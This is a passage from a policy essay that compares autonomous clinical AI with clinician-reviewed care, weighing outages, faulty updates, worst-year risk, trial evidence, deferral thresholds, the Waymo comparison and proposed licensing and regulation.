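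A clinician acting as a reserve also needs to know where the AI left off. *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) argues that hand-overs between people are among the riskiest moments in medicine, and that nobody has established how an AI should hand a patient to a doctor, such as whether the doctor should see a long list of possible diagnoses or only the most likely ones. A short list may leave out a dangerous diagnosis, while a long list may obscure it or lead to unnecessary tests. An autonomous system must also recognise which cases to hand over, and Goodman and Morgan think LLMs are much worse at expressing uncertainty than at answering medical questions.

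*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI recommends a new landing order that an air traffic controller cannot understand in the time available. She may follow it without understanding it, or she may ignore it and, after a few such experiences, stop looking at the recommendations altogether. A doctor who receives three pages about a patient with chest pain has the same two bad options.

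The AI can write a summary when it hands over a case, but not when an outage cuts it off, so the summary must already be saved somewhere the outage does not reach. An autonomous clinic could save a one-page list on a local computer every few minutes, with the most urgent patients at the top. For each patient, the list would give the main symptoms, allergies, any drug the AI had changed in the past few days, pending test results, and the time of the last update. Putting the symptoms before the AI's diagnosis would let the doctor form her own view first. With this list, the two on-call clinicians in the earlier example, who could see only 30 of their 250 patients, would at least know which 30 to see.

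### Whether the reserve is worth its cost

Maintaining skills that clinicians don't use in normal care may harm patients more than it helps them. One comment collected by the Science Media Centre after the Polish study summed up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Clinicians have given up skills before when a machine did the job better, and few patients would want their doctor to practise on them without the best available help.

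A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose a clinic sees 100,000 patients a year and the AI gives ten more good answers per 100 patients than the clinicians do alone. If the clinic switches the AI off one day in 20 to keep the clinicians in practice, 5,000 patients are affected and about 500 of them get a worse answer. In 44 hours of downtime a year, the clinicians see about 500 patients. If the practice makes them six percentage points better during outages, the size of the Polish decline, 30 of these patients get a better answer, compared with the 500 who got a worse one. A month-long cyberattack would raise the gain to about 500, but a typical American hospital would expect a ransomware attack only once in 170 years.

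The calculation is a good argument against withholding a better AI from real patients so that clinicians can practise, but a much weaker one against practice on written cases or drills with the AI in the background. Two hours of written cases a month would take a little over 1% of a clinician's working year and would not deprive any patient of the AI.

The calculation also assumes that the clinicians are there in either case. Having too few of them causes the larger loss, because patients whom nobody sees get no answer. Employing clinicians as a reserve is expensive, and most clinics could not justify it for 44 hours a year. Several clinics could share a reserve if their outages came at different times, but if they all used the same AI, they would all need the reserve on the same day.

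Unaided skill also matters when the AI is running. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists reached the right answer despite a wrong AI suggestion more than twice as often as the least experienced. With an AI error rate of 1%, wrongful overrides at 2% and the 20-to-1 ratio, reviewers as good as the most experienced group would reduce the harm per 100 patients from 20 units to about 13, while reviewers like the least experienced group would reduce it only to 18. If relying on AI made experts perform more like beginners, the hospital would lose most of the benefit of having clinicians check the AI, as well as part of its reserve for outages.

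## Weighing rare severe failures against average gains

An autonomous system might harm fewer patients than a hybrid one in most years and many more in a few. One way to compare them is by expected harm, which is the sum of the harm from each possible failure multiplied by its probability. Researchers have measured very few of these figures for clinical AI, so the example below uses guesses. It is more useful for showing which guesses matter than for determining which system is safer.

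### A million encounters a year

Suppose a health system handles a million patient encounters a year, or about 2,740 a day. Suppose also that 1% of encounters under hybrid care end in severe harm, such as a death or permanent injury that good care would have prevented, and that autonomous care lowers this to 0.8% on ordinary days. That reduction would spare 2,000 people a year.

In return, the health system risks two rare failures. Each year there is a 10% chance that the AI goes down for ten days, for example after a ransomware attack on the vendor. Such an outage affects 27,400 encounters. Hybrid clinics could carry on more slowly, so assume that autonomy severely harms an extra 10% of these patients, or 2,740 people. There is also a 20% chance each year that a faulty update makes some of the AI's advice dangerous and runs for 30 days before anyone stops it. If it severely harms an extra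 5% of the 82,200 patients in that period, it harms 4,110 people.

The expected harm from both failures is

0.10 × 2,740 + 0.20 × 4,110 = 274 + 822 = 1,096 people a year.

Autonomy prevents 2,000 severe harms a year and causes 1,096, so 904 fewer people are severely harmed. If the everyday gain is only 0.1 percentage points, autonomy prevents 1,000 severe harms, and 96 more people are harmed than without it. The two arrangements cause equal severe harm at a gain of about 0.11 percentage points, or one patient in 900.

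### How much depends on each guess

The table changes one guess at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed guess | Harms prevented | Expected harms from failures | Result for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,096 | 904 fewer harms |
| Everyday gain is 0.1 points, not 0.2 | 1,000 | 1,096 | 96 more |
| Outage harms an extra 1%, not 10% | 2,000 | 849 | 1,151 fewer |
| Outage lasts 30 days, not 10 | 2,000 | 1,644 | 356 fewer |
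| Faulty update runs for 5 days, not 30 | 2,000 | 411 | 1,589 fewer |
| Faulty update has a 50% yearly chance, not 20% | 2,000 | 2,329 | 329 more |
| Faulty update harms an extra 15%, not 5% | 2,000 | 2,740 | 740 more |

The accuracy studies provide some evidence for the everyday gain. They suggest that AI alone gives about ten more good answers per 100 patients, so the gain would be 0.2 points if one in 50 of those better answers prevented a severe harm. That rate seems possible for a service that sees many sick people, but optimistic for one that mostly renews prescriptions.

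The outage figures are probably too pessimistic. Neprash and colleagues found that ransomware attacks caused about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients already in hospital, and those patients were much sicker than people at an ordinary clinic. Severe harm includes more than death, but an extra 100 severe harms per 1,000 clinic patients would still be surprising. If the increase were 10 per 1,000, outages would severely harm only 27 people a year.

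The faulty update matters more because it accounts for three quarters of the expected harm from failures, and nobody has good data on how often one would happen or how long it would last. Even the 5% is hard to guess, because a hybrid clinic would receive the same bad update. Suppose the update gives dangerous advice to 15% of patients, all of whom would be severely harmed if they followed it. If hybrid clinicians catch a third of these errors, as the physicians did with CORA, they protect 5% of patients and the other 10% are still harmed. If they catch fewer, the autonomous clinic's disadvantage is smaller.

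But reviewers can also report the problem. If one does so on the second day and the hybrid clinics switch the AI off, their patients avoid almost all the harm of the remaining 28 days. The disadvantage of autonomy then rises to nearly 15%, which is enough to make it worse than the hybrid overall.

If the yearly chances and the rates of extra harm are all half as large as in the example, failures harm about 270 people a year, and if they are all twice as large, failures harm about 4,400. The 2,000 harms that autonomy prevents fall well within this range, so someone who already favours either arrangement can easily find plausible numbers to support it. The best figure to estimate more precisely is how long the faulty update lasts, because a health system can measure this by planting a harmless fault and timing how long staff take to find it.

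### The worst years

A 20% chance of harming 4,110 people has the same expected harm as a certainty of harming 822. Many people would still prefer the certain harm to 822, because they worry about what harming 4,110 people in one year would do to the health system.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for this worry by averaging losses over only a stated worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of years. Bank regulators use it, under the name expected shortfall, to decide how much capital banks need against trading losses.

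We can apply it here by assuming that the outage and the faulty update happen independently, each at most once a year. A year can then have neither event, only the outage, only the faulty update, or both.

| Kind of year | Chance | Harms from failures | Compared with hybrid care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 72% | 0 | 2,000 fewer |
| Outage only | 8% | 2,740 | 740 more |
| Faulty update only | 18% | 4,110 | 2,110 more |
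| Both | 2% | 6,850 | 4,850 more |

The worst 5% of years consist of the 2% with both failures and another 3% with a faulty update only. The CVaR is therefore

(2 × 4,850 + 3 × 2,110) / 5 ≈ 3,200 more severe harms than under hybrid care.

On average, autonomy harms 904 fewer people a year, but by CVaR, the average harm in the worst 5% of years, it harms about 3,200 more. The results differ because CVaR excludes the 72% of years in which nothing goes wrong. The 5% cutoff is a convention, and a wider one reduces autonomy's excess harm to about 2,700 people a year for the worst 10% of years and about 190 for the worst half.

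A planner can combine the two measures by giving each a weight. With these numbers, she would choose hybrid care if she gave the worst 5% of years more than 22% of the weight, and autonomy if less. If staff could find a faulty update within five days, the CVaR would fall to about 1,000 and the average gain would rise to 1,589. She would then choose autonomy unless the worst years had more than 61% of the weight. Finding faults quickly can therefore settle some disagreements between people who weight the two measures differently.

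CVaR also reflects the benefit of splitting patients between vendors, which expected harm does not. Suppose two vendors each serve half of the patients, with the same risks as before but independent failures. The expected harm is still 1,096 people a year, but everyone's AI is much less likely to fail in the same year, so the CVaR falls from about 3,200 to about 2,300. The benefit would be smaller if both vendors relied on the same cloud company or their models shared errors.

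The chance that autonomy harms more people than hybrid care also depends on the length of the period. It is 28% in a single year but falls to about 7% over ten years, because good and bad years partly balance out. This is reassuring only if the guesses are right. If the true chance of a faulty update is 50% every year, a longer period makes it more certain that autonomy will harm more people than hybrid care.

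### For and against paying to avoid a disaster

A planner is risk-averse if she accepts a worse average in exchange for a less terrible worst case. One argument for risk aversion is that clinics have limited surge capacity, the number of extra patients they can take at short notice. If an outage affects ten patients a day, a neighbouring clinic can probably see them all, but if it affects 2,740 a day, most have to wait and each patient is in more danger. This supports using a higher rate of harm for large outages in the calculation, rather than accepting a worse average. The 10% in the example may already include the effect of crowding, in which case adding a penalty for crowding would count it twice.

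Another argument for caution is that some harm is irreversible. This argument applies better to the health system as a whole than to individual deaths, which are just as irreversible when ordinary mistakes cause them. Hospitals that have let their reserve of clinicians shrink cannot rebuild it in a bad year. While nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a faulty update is 2% or 50%, being able to go back to clinician-run care is worth something. But patients miss everyday gains while hospitals keep that option open, so the argument supports a few years of caution better than a permanent ban.

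A disaster could also destroy patients' trust. Suppose that after a faulty update, 5% of patients switch to hybrid care for a year. They lose the 0.2-point advantage, which leads to about 100 more severe harms, few compared with the 4,110 people the update harmed. But if half of all patients switched for four years, there would be about 4,000 more severe harms, nearly as many as the update caused. The number would be higher still if some of them stopped seeking care altogether.

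The main argument against risk aversion is that a patient harmed by an ordinary mistake matters as much as one harmed in a disaster. In the example, a planner who chose hybrid care for 20 years to avoid the worst disasters would expect about 18,000 more cases of severe harm than with autonomous care, even after counting the harm from autonomous systems' outages and faulty updates. These patients would be easy to overlook because they would be harmed one at a time, without news coverage.

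Some patients also have no physician to fall back on. In *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an emergency physician who has joined an AI health company argues that cost and doctor shortages leave Americans to choose "between AI and nothing". The author describes a diabetic who had not seen his specialist for months because appointments were scarce. Only 1% of heart failure patients receive the recommended drugs, and more than half die within five years.

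For people in this position, an outage mostly means returning to the care they had before, so it does almost no harm. Their everyday gain is probably much larger than 0.2 points. A faulty update could still hurt them, and they might have no one to notice the mistake.

It is less clear how many people this describes. The article reports that one in three Americans now uses chatbots to diagnose symptoms and direct care, double the share a year earlier, but many of them presumably also have a doctor. The argument also supports autonomous AI only where clinicians are missing, which is a weaker claim than the one in the JAMA essay.

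### How the public judges harm by AI

Emanuel expects the public to judge AI more harshly than it judges doctors. He told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine".

Research by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School, supports him. They compared people's reactions to medical injuries in hospital involving AI, a human doctor or both. When AI was involved, people held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to say they would take legal action.

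A companion study compared three ways for the doctor and the AI to work together: the AI did the main task with limited oversight, the doctor reviewed the AI's output, or the doctor combined the AI's input with an independent assessment. In the third version, participants held the hospital significantly less responsible and were less likely to complain. They were reacting to described events, so their responses may not predict what injured patients and their families would do.

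This gives hospitals a financial reason to keep doctors involved, whether or not they make care safer. American patients file about 17,000 malpractice lawsuits a year, with payouts of $4 billion. A hospital could therefore save money by using a reviewer who reassures the public, even if she makes more answers wrong than she corrects, as the physicians did with CORA.

Public distrust can also make the AI less accurate. In another study that the school describes, by Reis and colleagues (2026), people reported made-up symptoms, as in the Oxford study. They gave poorer descriptions when they believed they were writing to an AI rather than a doctor. The effect was moderate, but ordinary tests of a model would miss it because the information is lost before the model receives it. If a disaster made patients more suspicious, even those who kept using the AI might get worse advice. However, people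 who are really ill may be more forthcoming than the study's participants.

If people simply dislike machines, a death from AI is no worse than a death from a tired doctor, and a planner who gave it more weight would sacrifice some patients to other people's prejudice. But if distrust makes people avoid care or hide their symptoms, the resulting harm belongs in the calculation as an additional harm, which planners can estimate like any other.

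### What a trial can rule out

A trial in which nobody comes to severe harm does not prove that the risk is zero. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result is the 95% upper bound. Solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

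Even if none of the AI's recommendations in the study of 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai would have caused severe harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm would be 3/461, or 0.65%. At that rate, a million encounters would lead to severe harm for 6,500 people, more than three times the 2,000 that autonomy spares in the example. The study could not have ruled out a rate that high, however good the AI's average performance was.

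The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* comments on what appears to be the same study. Most of the patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, the researchers excluded incomplete records, and the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. The physicians who judged the recommendations were also not blinded. Withholding a recommendation when unsure is sensible, but the remaining cases provide little evidence about the patients most likely to come to harm.

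A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to show that autonomy reduces severe harm from 1% to 0.8%, under the usual standards, which accept a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 10,000 patients in total, far too few to detect a reduction that small. A trial with 70,000 patients would be expensive but possible, particularly for an online service that already sees that many people.

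Treating more patients does not improve estimates of how often common-cause failures occur. If an AI treats a million people in a year and no faulty update occurs, the health system has observed only one year without a faulty update. The rule of three should therefore be applied to years of operation, and it then gives very weak bounds on the failure rate.

| Years without a shared failure | Highest rate not ruled out |
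|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 5 | 0.6 a year |
| 15 | 0.2 a year |
| 30 | 0.1 a year |

A vendor would need about 15 years without a shared failure to show that such failures happen less than once every five years, as the example assumes for faulty updates. Counting updates instead of years gives the same upper bound. At 12 updates a year, five years without a failure contain 60 safe updates, so the upper bound is 3/60, or 5% per update, which is again 0.6 failures a year.

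The 15 years of evidence would also have to come from comparable systems. GPT-4 is about three and a half years old, and companies have already replaced it several times. A clean record with one model is limited evidence about its successor, especially if the vendor has also changed the cloud company or the surrounding software.

Health systems can learn somewhat faster by pooling their records. Five vendors that each run for three years together provide 15 years of operation, if their failures are independent. Health systems can also count near misses, such as faulty updates that staff stop within an hour, which should be more common than disasters. They can run drills to test how much harm a failure would do. These methods don't replace 15 years of experience, but they provide much better evidence about the safety of the whole system than the number of satisfied patients does.

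### The comparison with driverless cars

Emanuel and Baker-Butler claimed in their reply to Wachter that human drivers kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would, which would mean that driverless cars kill about 41% fewer. Their comparison with hybrid care is attractive because driverless cars have a long record with real people, which autonomous clinical AI lacks.

Waymo's record on injuries is very good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) covered the first 7.14 million miles and found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 79%. Waymo now reports more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the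 95% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

These are the company's own figures, and they depend on its estimate of what human drivers would have done. According to *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the human figures come from police reports and state data on miles driven. People do not report every minor injury, so Waymo applies a 32% correction. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be around three quarters.

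An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found much the same over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers had. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles qualified. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the cars had driven few miles there.

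This evidence does not fully support the claim about deaths. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. With numbers that small, one more or one fewer death would greatly change the comparison. Waymo's cars have had so few serious crashes that a large reduction in deaths is likely, but the "70% more" figure is an extrapolation.

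The studies also compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers, who are a poor match for physicians using AI. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or exhausted. Part of Waymo's advantage comes from its cars never being any of these. Physicians are often tired, but few are drunk at work, so replacing them with AI would bring a smaller gain. A physician using AI is more like an attentive driver in a new car with good safety features, and neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's figures isolate that group.

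Crash rates and severity also depend on location. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes do less damage. Earlier Waymo figures put the rate of serious crashes for human drivers at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. An average for clinical AI could hide similar differences between a quiet rural practice and a crowded emergency department.

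Cars are also better protected against a shared failure. A car that loses its connection or its sensors can usually slow down and stop, which is reasonably safe, but a clinical system that stops does not help a patient with chest pain. Failures in cars are also noticed sooner. If an update made cars ignore red lights, people would notice the crashes within hours, and the company could stop the fleet. If an update made a clinical AI choose the wrong blood thinner, the bleeding might begin weeks later, and each patient's doctor might blame the disease. The 30 days in the example would be unrealistically long for cars but quite possible in medicine.

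Even for cars, the miles driven are mainly evidence about ordinary crashes. About five and a half years passed between the start of the IIHS data in 2021 and June 2026. If no fault had affected the whole fleet in that time, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to about one every two years. The driverless record shows that a machine can be much safer than the average person at a difficult task, which supports half of the JAMA paper's argument, but it can't establish how often an autonomous system used by everyone would fail all at once.

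### Human care has a tail too

Emanuel and Baker-Butler attribute 12 million wrong diagnoses a year to American doctors, or nearly 33,000 a day. An AI that had made that many in a single day would probably not win approval. People accept this many errors from doctors partly because they are spread across thousands of clinics.

The estimate has serious limits. It covers only adults in outpatient care and extrapolates from a few studies of patient records, in which reviewers judged in hindsight whether a diagnosis was wrong. Many wrong diagnoses do little harm, such as mistaking one mild virus for another. The figure also does not show how many of the errors an AI would have avoided, since some patients have no sign of the disease when they first seek help. Emanuel himself told Southwick that doctors' rate of misdiagnosis is high but that "we don't know exactly how high".

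More precise numbers would help estimate the everyday gain from autonomy but not the tail risk, because 12 million errors spread evenly over the year are part of the average. In the example, the 0.2-point gain already includes the errors that AI would prevent, so adding the 12 million to the other side of the comparison would count them twice.

The example leaves out the tail risks of human care, though. Doctors can all make the same mistake for years, as many American doctors did when they prescribed opioid painkillers too freely from the late 1990s. Many clinicians can also become unavailable at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an epidemic that keeps many clinicians at home for 60 days and severely harms an extra 2% of patients under hybrid care. Such an epidemic would severely harm about 3,300 extra people, or 66 a year on average after accounting for the 2% chance. An autonomous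 service could keep seeing patients throughout.

Adding the epidemic raises autonomy's average advantage from 904 people a year to 970. It also gives hybrid care some very bad years, so a planner who looks only at the worst years can no longer treat hybrid care as the safe choice. Software faults and epidemics rarely have the same cause, so a health system is protected against both if either its AI or its clinicians can keep it running when the other is unavailable.

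## Granting autonomy task by task: deferral, licences and device rules

A health system can let an AI act alone where it performs well and keep clinicians for the rest. This could preserve much of the everyday gain from autonomy. It offers less protection against shared failures, because a faulty update can also corrupt the AI's judgement of which cases it handles well.

### How deferral works

In deferral, an AI acts on the cases where its confidence passes a threshold and sends the others to a clinician. For example, an AI that reads mammograms gives each one a score for the likelihood of cancer. Its developer runs it on thousands of old mammograms from women whose later health is on record, to find a score below which cancer is very rare. In the clinic, the AI reports every mammogram below that score as normal, and a radiologist reads the others.

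Loosening the threshold for clearing women saves radiologists work but misses more cancers. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. With a strict threshold, the AI clears 5,000 women and misses one cancer, while with a looser one it clears 7,000 and misses four. The looser threshold saves radiologists 2,000 readings, but the AI clears three more women with cancer, although a radiologist might have missed some of those cancers too.

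Health Imaging describes a system of this kind from the German company Vara, whose staff helped test it on old mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI clears normal cases and assists the radiologist with the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

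Out of 1,000 cancers, deferral would miss 102, compared with 128 for the radiologist and 154 for the AI. This result adds usefully to Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews, in which few experiments divided the work this way. It does not contradict the JAMA essay, whose claim concerns AIs that outperform people, because here the radiologists outperformed the AI. No patient's care depended on the test, and some of the gain may come from the help the radiologists received with the harder cases.

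A Swedish trial of 105,934 women, called MASAI, tested a more cautious version that reduced human review without removing it. In one group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

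The main result was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find between a clear screening result and the next appointment. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. Chance alone could produce such a gap. But the AI group did at least as well, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the reduction in reading workload at 44.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the false-positive rate in an interim analysis was 1.5% in both groups.

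Deferral protects patients only from errors that the AI is unsure about. The LLMs that repeatedly gave asthma patients less urgent advice might never have referred them to a clinician. A false note in the record could also make an AI more confident in a wrong answer. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares a human "on the loop" to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student turns up at the office.

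A threshold can also stop working when the patients or equipment change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, which did not affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. A clinic could detect some of these shifts by tracking the share of cases the AI refers. If it normally refers 37% and one morning refers 20%, staff should stop using it and investigate, even if no single answer looks wrong.

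### When nobody can take the deferred cases

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It was the first diagnostic AI to work without a clinician reading its images. In its main trial of 900 patients, it found 87.2% of those with the disease, correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and could grade the images of 96.1% of patients, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

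A later trial, ACCESS, offered young people with diabetes an autonomous AI eye examination during an ordinary visit. All of them completed it, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that only 64% of those with abnormal results then saw an eye-care provider. In Rwanda, attendance after an immediate AI-supported result was 51.5%, up from 39.6% when patients waited for a human to grade the images. Both results are clear improvements on ordinary care, but between a third and a half of the patients who needed a specialist still did not see one.

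Cautious systems create more of this work. In an NHS service for suspected skin cancer, an AI detected 95.3% of cancers and dermatologists detected 88.5%, according to *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. But only 46.5% of the AI's positive results were correct, compared with 62.1% of the dermatologists'.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 patients a day and defers 200 of them to its four clinicians, who can see no more than that. If two clinicians fall ill, 100 patients a day join a queue. If the AI fails instead, all 1,000 patients need a clinician and 800 a day join the queue. A manager could shorten the first queue by lowering the confidence threshold, but the AI would then decide cases it was previously too unsure to handle, with fewer clinicians to notice its mistakes.

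Screening programmes can usually tolerate a short delay. If the Swedish programme cut its radiologists' hours by 44.3% and then lost the AI, it would need about 80% more reading time than it had, but most women could safely wait a few weeks. Chest X-rays are more urgent. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes letting AI report normal X-rays by itself in the UK, though clinicians could still ask a radiologist to look at them. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If the AI stopped, the normal X-rays would go back into that queue, mixed with the abnormal ones.

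When the software defers a patient with new symptoms to a clinician, the case needs a deadline for review as well as a place in the queue. If no clinician opens the case within 15 minutes, for example, the software could tell the patient which hospital to go to.

### A licence for clinical AI

Autonomy can also depend on the task. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and automatically treats dangerous rhythms that meet programmed criteria. *Beyond Terminator Narratives* (Modi, 2026) presents this as a model of supervised autonomy that medicine already accepts. The defibrillator's task is narrow enough for a clinician to specify when it should act. An LLM that assesses any symptom has no such criteria, so somebody has to decide which tasks it may perform.

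In a JAMA paper published online on 29 April 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a licence that would give an AI autonomy only for tasks on which it had shown competence. Wachter and Emanuel were on opposite sides of the autonomy dispute four months later, but because the licence depends on competence shown at each task, the proposal does not require either of them to be right.

Bergman explained the plan in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US health department and fund it with developers' fees. An AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor, with clinicians reviewing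 its cases.

The licence would cover defined tasks in a particular setting. It might let an AI in a rural health centre take histories and recommend next steps, but require a clinician's approval for prescriptions. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout, and would not be renewed if the AI no longer met the standard.

Bressman and colleagues (2025), whose general approach Bergman's team endorses, earlier proposed a way for a regulator to act sooner. In the table that Penn LDI reproduces, a digital licensing board would receive complaints and could put an AI on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Hospitals could switch off a model locally if it missed their own quality thresholds. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends also letting someone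 outside the team running the AI trigger a review, which would help when that team has a financial reason to keep the AI running.

The exam would be a weak test for rare failures. Llama did well on licensing-exam questions in Sakib and colleagues' study, but a single false passage in the record often led it to a wrong answer. The supervised period would be more informative, but a few thousand cases are too few to rule out rare severe errors and might not include a single outage or faulty update. Regulators could test for such failures during this period by cutting the connection or planting a false note.

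Suspending an AI's licence could also cause a shared failure, because it would stop the AI in every clinic that used it, much as the government order stopped Fable 5. When a medical board suspends a doctor, her colleagues can usually see her patients, but the health centre in Bergman's example has lost most or all of its physicians and would have nobody to take over. A regulator might then leave a dangerous model running for fear of the harm from stopping it. Requiring each clinic to arrange a fallback before the AI starts work would make suspension more realistic.

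Some states may act before Congress does. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that an Iowa bill would license providers of autonomous AI medical services. An organisation of independent physicians opposes the bill because it wants a trained human as a safety check. Bergman would prefer states to leave competence testing to a federal office and concentrate on matters such as supervision and enforcement. A single federal standard would spare developers 50 sets of rules, but any mistake in it would apply nationwide.

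The professional bodies differ on how much authority an AI could ever earn. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* notes that the American College of Physicians wants AI to have only a supportive role. The AMA's chief executive qualified his call for physicians in the loop with the words "as it is today", according to Owens. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a non-binding framework that the AMA published on 13 October, under which an AI's authority depends on evidence and can change with its performance. The framework also tells clinicians to ask what happens if the AI fails. It is fairly close to the licensing proposal.

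### What current rules require

Neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. The FDA has authorised autonomous devices, such as IDx-DR, for narrow tasks. In January 2026, it updated its guidance on software that assists doctors. The Los Angeles Times reports that such software falls outside device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

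This exemption requires only that a physician be able to check the AI, whether or not she does. The physicians who used CORA could read its sources but caught only about a third of its errors. An LLM that advises doctors may therefore reach patients with less federal scrutiny than an autonomous one, although a faulty update could make both dangerous. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI.

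State permission does not remove federal requirements. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh argue in the New England Journal of Medicine that Utah's waiver for its prescription pilot may not make the system legal under federal law. Gerke told Technology Networks that the system does not appear to have gone through FDA review (*Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*).

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected devices that do need FDA review to plan how to find and fix security weaknesses, supply patches, and list each device's software components. The list helps a hospital check whether a newly discovered weakness affects its devices. If a maker corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. Most recalls are voluntary, and a software recall is often just an update. These rules do not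 require the maker to provide a substitute while the device is unavailable.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses all three failures. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it, and names automation bias as a danger. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, resilience to faults, and measures against attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs. Developers may use backup plans to achieve resilience, but could choose another method. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

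The closest American equivalents to a fallback requirement are general rules for health-care providers. The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic patient data, requires data backups and an emergency plan. Medicare requires hospitals to have an emergency plan and practise it.

| Rule | Does it require a human? | Does it require a tested fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for software that assists doctors | Yes, a physician who can review its reasons | No |
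| US cybersecurity duties for devices | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, people who can oversee and stop the AI | No, a backup is optional |
| HIPAA Security Rule | No | Partly, since hospitals have some discretion over testing |
| Medicare's emergency rules | No | Yes, but the exercise need not involve losing an AI |

A hospital can meet Medicare's exercise requirement with a hurricane drill, and the requirement may not apply to an online service. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), on which Iowa's bill is based, includes a wind-down plan to protect patients' continuity of care. That would help if a company closed its service in an orderly way, but a cyberattack can happen without warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a rollback plan, which lets a hospital return to its previous arrangement when a new AI goes wrong. This would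 be a good licence requirement, but it is currently only advice.

### How rare failures become known

Fierce Healthcare's *Weekly Rundown* reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network to AI errors in the last week of August 2026. Clinicians and hospitals can report an error confidentially and at no charge, even if somebody caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the person who submitted it, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a hazard.

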